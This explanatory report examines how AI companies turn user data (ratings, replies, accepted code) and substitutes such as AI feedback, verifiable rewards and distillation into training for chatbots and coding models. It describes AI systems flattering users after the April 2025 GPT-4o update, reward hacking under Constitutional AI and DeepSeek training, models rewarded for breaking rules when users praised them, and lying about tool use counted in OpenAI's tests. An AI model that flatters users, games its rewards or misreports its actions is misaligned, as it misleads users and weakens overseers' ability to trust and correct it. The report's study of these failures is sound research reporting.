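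Some examples have an empty answer, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, the best mix was one empty answer for every ten with code. With more empty answers, the model suggested code too rarely.

Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, it was 37.6% with the new model and 25.0% with the old one. The share of code written by the AI rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% internally and from 36.1% to 40.6% externally. As Tab's results show, a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, so the increase in acceptance rate may overstate the improvement. Dong and colleagues also refined their method throughout the five months, and the internal figures compare different periods instead of randomly assigned groups.

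Their own results suggest that this data protects a company from competitors less than they claim, because other large companies could collect enough of it. CodeBuddy had about 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The main experiment used 50,000 examples, less than 2% of that number, although many requests would not make good examples. The model also worked well for outsiders whose data it had not learned from, so a rival with thousands of its own programmers could start by collecting data from them, much as GitHub did with Microsoft's employees. A small startup would find this harder. Larger datasets might still give a lasting advantage, since performance on an offline test kept improving up to 200,000 examples, the largest number they tried.

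Cursor had far more usage data than this but still needed more computing power. When SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, Cursor (2026) emphasised that it would gain access to an enormous amount of computing power for training stronger models. SpaceX also gained control of a product that continuously produces new usage data.

### Rewards that need no user data

A company doesn't need users to obtain many of the rewards for training a coding model. It can run software tests, check whether code compiles, or compare a model's fix with one that a human programmer wrote. *Cadence* (2026) credits a method called SWE-RL with pioneering the use of such comparisons for coding agents. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding an agent at each step when programming tools report fewer problems or show that an edit is safer.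 These tools already produce such reports for human programmers.

Cursor also relies heavily on training without live users. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company started with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, trained it further on code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning in an imitation of the Cursor environment. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with rewards for success, brevity and elegance, and with written feedback on mistakes such as misusing a tool. Cursor also worked on the model's communication style and how much effort it put into a task, which existing benchmarks measure poorly. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for also training on real interactions: a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

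## What do companies build from chatbot conversations?

OpenAI's main private data are people's conversations with its models. These contain more information than clicks or accepted suggestions, because users explain in their own words what they want and often what was wrong with an answer. The company still has to work out whether a request like "make it shorter" is a complaint, and whether other users would want the shorter version.

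### What InstructGPT took from customers

OpenAI trained on customers' data before it launched ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of InstructGPT on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI told them it could use their data for training. OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to judge the answers.

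Training used RLHF, in the usual three steps:

1. GPT-3 imitated answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.
2. The reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, for each of which contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts, all from customers.

Contractors also wrote some of the prompts for the first two steps, because people rarely typed instructions into the original GPT-3 and OpenAI needed some to get started. The contractors based some of these prompts on the uses people had described when applying for access, so OpenAI drew on what it knew about its customers even for prompts it paid for.

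OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, to see whether public data would have done as well. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred the FLAN model to the model from step 1 only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model 26.8% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and answering questions. These tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Knowing what customers ask for was therefore probably valuable. But the step 1 model had also learned from answers that contractors wrote for OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prompts alone contributed.

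According to the paper, the model learned the preferences of "a specific group of people", not human values in general. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Customers influenced the model only through their prompts, and their interests could differ from their users'. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. OpenAI's first customers were also unrepresentative, because the waitlist had started with the company's employees.

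OpenAI drew InstructGPT's training prompts from its private data and paid people to judge which answers were good. Meta and RedNote later used their own logs in much the same way, Meta for its character chatbots and RedNote for its search model.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

ChatGPT gave OpenAI judgements from users, some of whom rated its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. By April 2025, 500 million people were using it each week. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw that month included a new reward based on these ratings, as well as changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

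An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the reward based on ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.82. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.76. Training starts to favour the flattering answer when the share passes about 29%, although neither reward has changed.

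OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish results for the same update without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Meta's chatbots also became more eager to please when Meta trained them on heart reactions, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI's ratings were partly responsible.

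OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before the release. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. Since ratings were part of both the reward and the test, a model that had learned to win approval would do well. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

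The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which a company can measure only if it has a product that people return to. It did not promise to stop training on ratings. Its other changes depend less on private data. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B test results are good.

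### How WildFeedback turns complaints into training data

Most people never rate an answer, but many reply to it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turn these replies into preference data:

1. GPT-4 looks for reactions in users' messages, using a list of nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out an error.
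2. It summarises what the user seems to want, such as shorter and more direct answers.
3. It writes a new answer with this summary in view. The new answer becomes the preferred one, and the answer that disappointed the user becomes the rejected one.
4. A smaller model learns to imitate the preferred answers, and then learns from the pairs using DPO.

In a second version, the smaller model writes both answers itself and sees the summary for only one of them. Small models often fail to act on the summary, so GPT-4 checks these pairs and discards any in which the answer written with the summary isn't better.

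Shi and colleagues applied the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 13% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained a reaction, and messages expressing dissatisfaction outnumbered those expressing satisfaction by more than three to one. The first version of the method produced 20,281 pairs.

The table compares it with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose prompts come from public instruction collections. For this test, GPT-4 wrote two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and chose the better one, without user feedback. The numbers are win rates on two benchmarks where an AI judge compares answers.

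| Model | AlpacaEval 2, before | With UltraFeedback | With WildFeedback | Arena-Hard, before | With UltraFeedback | With WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% | 15.4% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 20.6% | 32.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% | 24.9% | 27.6% | 27.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on GPT-4's answers and choices, which didn't require complaints from users. WildFeedback was about two points better than UltraFeedback in three of the six comparisons, roughly equal in two and slightly worse in one. When Qwen 2 generated its own answers, WildFeedback led by more on AlpacaEval 2, 42.6% to 38.3%.

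The Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback also beat the one trained on UltraFeedback on a test made from real complaints, winning 45.5% of the time and losing 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge had a checklist of what the user wanted. But GPT-4 wrote both the checklists and the summaries behind the training data, so the checklists may favour a model trained on GPT-4's interpretation of what users want.

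All the conversations in WildFeedback are public, although Microsoft employed or hosted most of the researchers. The list of signs came from an earlier system called SPUR, which had learned them from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings came from a Microsoft product, private data influenced the method. However, Shi and colleagues published the definitions, so other companies can use them without the ratings.

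### How noisy are users' replies?

GPT-4's labels in WildFeedback agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, but annotators can also misjudge how a user felt. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 users' own ratings of 6,474 chatbot replies, on a scale from 1 to 5. AI judges predicted each rating from the conversation up to that point. A judge modelled on SPUR had a correlation of only 0.13 with the real ratings. The best judge, which also had access to the same user's ratings of earlier conversations, reached 0.36. The judges didn't see the user's next message, so this isn't a direct test of WildFeedback. But it suggests that satisfaction depends heavily on the person, which gives an advantage to companies that keep a history of each user.

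Even a clear complaint may apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a company shouldn't train its model to give everyone vegan recipes. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asks the same question.

Rewarding a model when users praise it can teach it to break its rules. In one of the two public datasets that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model do this, and users praised it for complying.

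The same study tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training a model. GPT-4o mini rewrote disappointing answers from WildChat, either with the complaint or from the original question alone, and a smaller model, Vicuna, learned from the rewrites. Including the complaints raised Vicuna's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions, but lowered it from 28.0 to 23.4 on one with longer, harder questions. This may be because the harder questions already state exactly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the question less closely.

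Researchers at Meta got larger gains from WildChat after filtering it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26.5% of users' messages were further attempts at a request that included some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. The researchers had Llama 3.1 rewrite its answers using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the new versions. Without a quality filter, this raised its scores by about 3 points on both a test of how well its answers suited particular users and a set of standard benchmarks. With the filter, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points, respectively.

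The filter relied on reward models, so it's not obvious how much of this improvement came from the users. Jin and colleagues included a useful control, in which the model wrote new answers without seeing the feedback or its first attempt:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Test with particular users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 32.5% |
| New answers, without feedback | 34.7% | 46.3% |
| Rewritten answers, with feedback | 35.2% | 52.0% |

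Almost all of the gain on the standard benchmark appeared without the feedback, but feedback accounted for nearly a third of the gain on the test with particular users. A second experiment had a similar result. Giving the reward model a summary of each user's past conversations barely changed the AlpacaEval score (77.9% against 77.0%) but raised the personalisation score from 52.7% to 61.0%.

These results suggest that users' conversations are most valuable for learning what individuals like, and that a company can get much of the general improvement from reward models. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, much of the benefit is within-user learning. Data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from 10, so variety also matters, but even a small startup could find that many users.

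### Learning from a complaint in hindsight

A method from researchers at ETH Zurich, MIT and the University of Zurich needs no reward model, labels or rewritten answers. Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often correct itself once it has read the user's reply. They show the model the reply in advance and measure how much this changes the probability of each token in its original answer:

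signal for a token = log(probability with the reply / probability without the reply)

One of their examples is a user who asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that she wanted only one word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding the objection to the model's context leaves the probability of "YES" at 0.6 but lowers the probability of continuing with "water" from 0.3 to 0.03. The signal is then 0 for "YES" and about −2.3 for "water", so training discourages the extra words without affecting the answer. If the user instead moves to a new subject, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

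This should make the method less sensitive to noise. To test this, Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that WildFeedback had selected because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
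| Arena-Hard, mostly maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Random conversations did little harm or good, and the gains from the selected ones were modest. The method cannot distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to manipulate the model. Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, especially if it keeps adapting to each person.

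The method is designed for on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained. The answers in WildChat came from older OpenAI models, so the researchers had to use an approximation. A company with a live chatbot could train on its current model's own answers. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from continuous training on a live product, though they haven't tested this. These possible gains give companies a reason to seek permission to train on current chats, as Anthropic did when it changed its data terms in 2025.

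### Testing new models on real conversations

Companies can also use conversations to test a model without rewarding it. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that takes real ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the next reply. OpenAI then checks how often the replies contain any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. It removes identifying information before the test and uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data.

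Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI used these simulations to predict how often the model would misbehave. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Difficult prompts can reveal that a model is capable of misbehaving, but they don't represent what people normally ask, and models are more likely to recognise them as a test. The simulation is less realistic when a model uses tools, because it has to use substitutes for the tools' real responses.

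In another method, OpenAI has AI judges search past conversations for points where the user became more negative, then assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. The company stresses that it doesn't train the model to improve users' moods. This is a safer use of approval than the reward in the April 2025 update because a mistaken signal only leads to an unnecessary check, though the method would still miss flattery that users enjoy.

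These tests depend on private data more clearly than the training methods do. Anyone can download WildChat and repeat the experiments of Shi, Jin or Buening, but only OpenAI can check its 92% figure or rerun the A/B test that missed the sycophancy. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) consider whether outside researchers could run a similar simulation using WildChat. One difficulty is that WildChat's users may have avoided private subjects, because they got free access to the chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A public dataset probably contains too few of these conversations to show how a new model would handle them.

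## What do companies do when they lack user data or leave it unused?

A company without millions of users can have a model judge answers, train on problems with checkable solutions, or copy a rival's model. Apple has many users but promises not to train its main models on their private data, so it looks for other ways to learn what they need. The better these substitutes work, the less advantage a company gets from owning user data.

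### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic published its best-known alignment method in December 2022, three months before it released its first Claude model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles and had models apply them:

1. The researchers start with a chatbot that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it often complies with harmful requests.
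2. They give it a prompt that tries to provoke a harmful answer. They then ask it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, and repeat this until they have four rewrites.
3. A model that has had no post-training learns to imitate the rewrites, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
4. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads one of the principles and estimates the probability that each answer fits it better.
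5. A reward model learns from these AI judgements and from human judgements of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then works as it does in RLHF.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the rewrite explains that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and could be illegal.

The method still used a lot of human data. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote the rest.

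Bai and colleagues give four reasons for developing the method. They wanted AI to help supervise other AI as models approach or exceed human abilities. They wanted a chatbot that explains its objections instead of giving evasive replies. They wanted the training goals to be easy to read, because nobody can summarise tens of thousands of private labels. They also wanted to be able to change those goals without collecting new labels.

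Bai and colleagues do not list a shortage of user data among their reasons for using AI supervision. They say it may be more efficient than human feedback, but the feedback it replaced came from paid crowdworkers, not users. Anthropic's lack of a popular chatbot may have made the method more attractive, but the paper contains no evidence of this.

The evasive replies came from the crowdworkers' labels. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked them to judge which answers were more harmful, and a reply like "I can't answer that" did well because it is harmless. By the final tests, the company was telling crowdworkers to prefer answers that engage with the question. The crowdworkers rated the chatbot trained on AI feedback as less harmful than one trained on the old human labels, but the changed instructions gave the first chatbot an advantage. The test therefore doesn't show that AI judges are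 better than people given the same instructions.

Training on AI feedback can also lead to reward hacking. With too much training, the chatbot began telling people who asked harmful questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", much as Meta's chatbot, trained on heart reactions, kept saying goodbye. When the judging model reasoned step by step, its confidence in every choice was close to 100%, which made the chatbot's answers extreme. The researchers made the answers less extreme by limiting that confidence to between 40% and 60%.

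Any company with a capable model can use AI feedback, so it reduces the advantage of owning user data wherever people can write down what they want. It helps less with preferences that nobody has noticed or put into words, which users' behaviour might reveal. Companies with large logs, such as RedNote and Microsoft, also use AI judges, and Chalkidis describes a general shift in alignment from human data to model-generated data. Using AI feedback is therefore weak evidence that a company lacks data of its own.

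### Anthropic gains access to more conversations

A later policy change at Anthropic partly tests whether a company's methods change when its access to data does. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on more of its customers' conversations. According to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), the company had previously trained on them only if users opted in, but the new policy allowed it to do so unless they opted out.

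Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applies the change to new or resumed chats on the Free, Pro and Max plans. It also includes sessions with the programming tool Claude Code, which could provide the kind of user signals that other makers of coding tools collect. Existing users had until 8 October to choose whether to allow training on their data. Anthropic keeps data from people who allow it for five years, and from people who refuse for 30 days. The change does not apply to business, government or education customers, or to developers who use the API (the service for building Claude into other software), so a lot of Claude's use remains outside it.

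Less than five months after the announcement, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which replaced the old list of principles with a long explanation of the values the company wants Claude to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the document now plays "an even more central role in training". Anthropic has Claude use it to write training conversations, produce answers that fit the values it describes and rank possible answers.

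So Anthropic gained access to more user data and kept written principles at the centre of its method. This counts against a simple version of the claim that data determines method, in which a company with more chats would switch to rewards based on users' reactions. But the evidence is weak because Anthropic hasn't published how it trains on the chats. It could, for example, use them as prompts and still have Claude judge the answers against the constitution. When Anthropic changed its terms, it said the chats would improve its detection of harmful content and Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning. Five months is also a short time to redesign a training process, and Anthropic already had data from users who had opted in.

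*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason not to reward whatever users like. It warns that products optimised for engagement can fail people's long-term interests, and it says Claude should not be sycophantic. This guidance is about Claude's behaviour and doesn't rule out any kind of training data, but a reward based on hearts or return visits would fit badly with it.

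Anthropic evidently expected users' chats to add something to its existing methods. If AI feedback had captured everything useful in the chats, the company would have had little reason to ask for them or to keep them for five years.

### How Apple learns from emails it doesn't collect

Apple has a clearer connection between restricted data and the choice of method. Apple says that it doesn't use people's private data or their interactions with its products to train its foundation models, the general models behind its AI features. But a model that summarises emails has to work on the kinds of email people actually receive, so Apple developed a way to find out what these are like without collecting any:

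1. A language model writes a large set of synthetic emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30.
2. Apple turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its topic, language and length. It sends these to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
3. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the closest match.
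4. Apple collects the devices' choices with random noise added, so it can learn which synthetic emails are most popular but not which one any particular device chose.
5. Apple uses the popular ones to train or test its models. It can also write variations, such as replacing tennis with soccer, and poll devices again.

The privacy protection comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 devices choose between four synthetic emails. Each device secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the device votes for its true match, and if it lands tails, it votes for one of the four at random. About 5,000 votes will be random, or 1,250 for each email. Apple can subtract these and double what remains:

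| Synthetic email | Devices with this true match | Expected votes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis invitation | 4,000 | 3,250 | (3,250 − 1,250) × 2 = 4,000 |
| Parcel delivery | 3,000 | 2,750 | (2,750 − 1,250) × 2 = 3,000 |
| Work meeting | 2,500 | 2,500 | (2,500 − 1,250) × 2 = 2,500 |
| Lost parrot | 500 | 1,500 | (1,500 − 1,250) × 2 = 500 |

The real totals would vary a little by chance, but the ranking of the top two would almost certainly be right. A single vote reveals much less. A device votes for the parrot 62.5% of the time if the parrot is its true match and 12.5% of the time if it isn't, so most of the votes for the parrot come from devices with a different match. One true match can make a vote at most five times as likely as another would, and a stricter system would add more noise to lower that limit.

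Having many users matters more because of the noise. With 100 devices and the same proportions, parcel delivery would get more votes than the tennis invitation about one time in five. Apple uses a similar method to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji, and sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it.

With this method, Apple can learn which topics and styles are common, but not whether anyone liked a summary. The method serves the same purpose as the prompts that OpenAI and RedNote took from their logs, and Apple still needs another source of judgements about the answers. The company has not said how much the synthetic emails improve its summaries.

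Apple's promise clearly affected its method, because the company says it built the system this way to protect privacy. But the system does little to reduce Apple's data advantage, because although anyone can generate synthetic emails, only a company with access to many people's devices can find out which ones resemble their real emails.

### What automatic checks can replace

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that solves reasoning problems, without users or annotators judging its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifiable reward with two parts. The first checks whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. The second checks whether the model has put its reasoning between the right markers.

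For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model can't learn from them. DeepSeek therefore needed problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

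Training used about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 answers each), and no person had to grade any of them. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a reward model for these problems because they had found that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

R1-Zero was much weaker at tasks without a correct answer. It wrote poorly, mixed English and Chinese, and did badly on tests of general helpfulness. DeepSeek added more stages of training to turn it into R1. The table compares R1-Zero with the model before and after the last stage, which combined automatic checks with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

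| Test | R1-Zero | Before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| General helpfulness (Arena-Hard) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The extra stages barely changed the maths score but greatly improved the others. The helpfulness reward came from a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data.

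The jump on the helpfulness tests may overstate the improvement. AI judges score both tests, and DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format when it used V3 to judge the training pairs. R1 may have partly learned to produce answers that this kind of judge scores highly. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with the preference reward risked reward hacking.

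Automatic checks also can't determine when a model should refuse a request. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek still rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and recommended adding a separate risk control system.

Verifiable rewards make user data much less of an advantage in maths and in programming tasks with good tests. Guo and colleagues conclude that better reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power. A company can get all of these without users, though a rich company can afford more of them. The checks do almost nothing to replace data about tone, taste or what people want help with. DeepSeek filled that gap with AI feedback, some human annotation and prompts partly from its own users.

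### How distillation copies the results of private data

A chatbot's answers reflect the judgements used to train it. Suppose a company learns from a million ratings that people who ask for a recipe want to see the ingredients first, and it trains its chatbot to put them first. A rival can then teach its own model the same habit with a few hundred of the chatbot's answers, without ever seeing the ratings. The rival can also ask the chatbot which of two answers is better and use the replies as preference data.

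Distillation can also happen by accident. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They write that this part of training used only ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add OpenAI's output.

The US government accuses DeepSeek of copying on purpose. In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say DeepSeek used this material to train R1 and V3. The companies allegedly got around restrictions by using proxy networks and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

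The NSA, CISA and the FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its covert, industrial-scale use in breach of the American companies' terms. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House made a similar distinction in July when it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

China rejected the US advisory on distillation. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and accused the US of a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory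 as unfounded accusations and smears*, reports that the Foreign Ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears".

Both governments and the companies have a strong interest in this dispute. The most specific public figures come from Anthropic, which said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is about 670 exchanges per account. The total is far larger than the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, although a copied answer and a human ranking contain different information. Even if the figures are right, they measure how much data the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. DeepSeek's account of R1 and the American account could both be partly true, since a company can train on automatic checks and copied answers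 at different stages.

Of the four substitutes, distillation most weakens the advantage a company gets from preference data, because every answer the company sells reveals a little of what it has learned. But the copy will usually be behind the original, and the rival has to keep collecting answers as the original improves. The copy also inherits the original's faults, such as flattery, and the rival lacks the user data that might expose them. The rival can't copy what the company does with its logs in private either, such as OpenAI's tests of new models on real conversations.

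## Does the data at hand change what companies mean by alignment?

A company that copies a rival's answers or training method may also copy the rival's idea of a good answer. This makes it harder to tell whether private data affects what companies mean by alignment. Companies make very similar general statements about alignment, whatever data they hold, but individual product teams describe their goals quite differently.

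### What companies say about their main models

Chalkidis surveyed six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) for answers to ten questions. Three were about which objectives the company chose, who chose them, and which took priority when they conflicted. The rest were about the human judgements used in training, including how the company hired annotators, selected prompts and filtered the results, and whether it published the data.

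All five companies named some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Google has search logs, Meta has social reactions, Alibaba has shopping data, and Anthropic published its main early methods before it had a public chatbot. If a company's data strongly determined its idea of alignment, the qualities they named should differ more.

But the companies may agree because they borrowed the same three criteria. Chalkidis traces them to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic, who chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable". The words are also broad enough to cover different goals. In its early work, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

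A few differences might reflect the companies' businesses. Alibaba's report on Qwen 3 lists "engagement" and style alongside helpfulness. In its first Gemini report, Google asked for neutral answers grounded in "authoritative, consensus facts", as one might expect from a search company. These are single phrases in long reports, though, and Google also mentions creativity, which has no obvious connection to search logs.

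Chalkidis concludes that development teams most likely set the objectives on their company's behalf, but for half of the model families he found no explicit statement about who set them. He also graded each answer from 0 to 4 for how much the company disclosed. Only the early documents on GPT, Claude and Llama were detailed, and Anthropic was the only company to have published its preference data. He attributes the later decline in disclosure less to secrecy than to a shift of attention towards reasoning and the growing use of AI feedback. Because he compares public statements, companies that list the same objectives could still train for different ones.

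### What product teams aim for

Product teams state narrower goals. Han and colleagues want Meta's chatbot to deliver "utility, delight, and trust" to its users, and they train it on users' heart reactions. Jiang and colleagues, also at Meta, align their model with "high-performance ad text" and measure performance by clicks. Wu and colleagues at RedNote want to satisfy "searcher preferences". Jackson and colleagues at Cursor never use the word "alignment", but they want to make programmers far more productive, and they reward suggestions that programmers accept.

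Meta describes its Llama models as helpful and safe, its chatbot as delightful and its ad writer as high-performing. Differences between the products can explain these descriptions more easily than leadership or culture can, since all three come from the same company.

Han and colleagues' account of how Meta chose hearts as a signal of satisfaction is more informative. They list other possible signals, including whether a user continues the conversation, the tone of her next message and whether she returns the next day. They say the choice "often begins with 'vibes'", which they check later. One requirement was that the signal be common enough to train on, so availability helped determine which signal Meta used as a proxy for satisfaction. They acknowledge that hearts are a proxy and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

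Researchers who present a method for training on clicks will describe a goal that clicks can measure, so some match between goal and signal is inevitable. RedNote is a partial exception, because user data helped it identify problems but users' behaviour was not the reward. Wu and colleagues analysed failures that users had reported and set three requirements in response: coping with unclear questions and unreliable evidence, being safe and accurate, and meeting users' needs.

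### What can each signal measure?

Hearts, clicks and accepted edits all record what people do, but a model could also follow what they say, what they mean or what is good for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible goals for alignment, and the table pairs each with the signals closest to it. The pairings are this report's inferences, because Gabriel wrote before most of these products existed.

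| Goal | The model does | Closest signal | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Prompts, with checks of format and length | What I meant |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | Complaints and corrections; the code a programmer ends up writing | Whether my intention is mistaken or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | Hearts, clicks, accepted edits, repeat searches | Harm I don't notice or choose to accept |
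| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | None directly; code that survives for weeks comes closer | Faults that never come to light |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | None directly; surveys of symptoms come closer | People who don't fill in surveys |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by a person's or society's standards | None directly; approval from opposing groups comes closer | Whether the groups are right |

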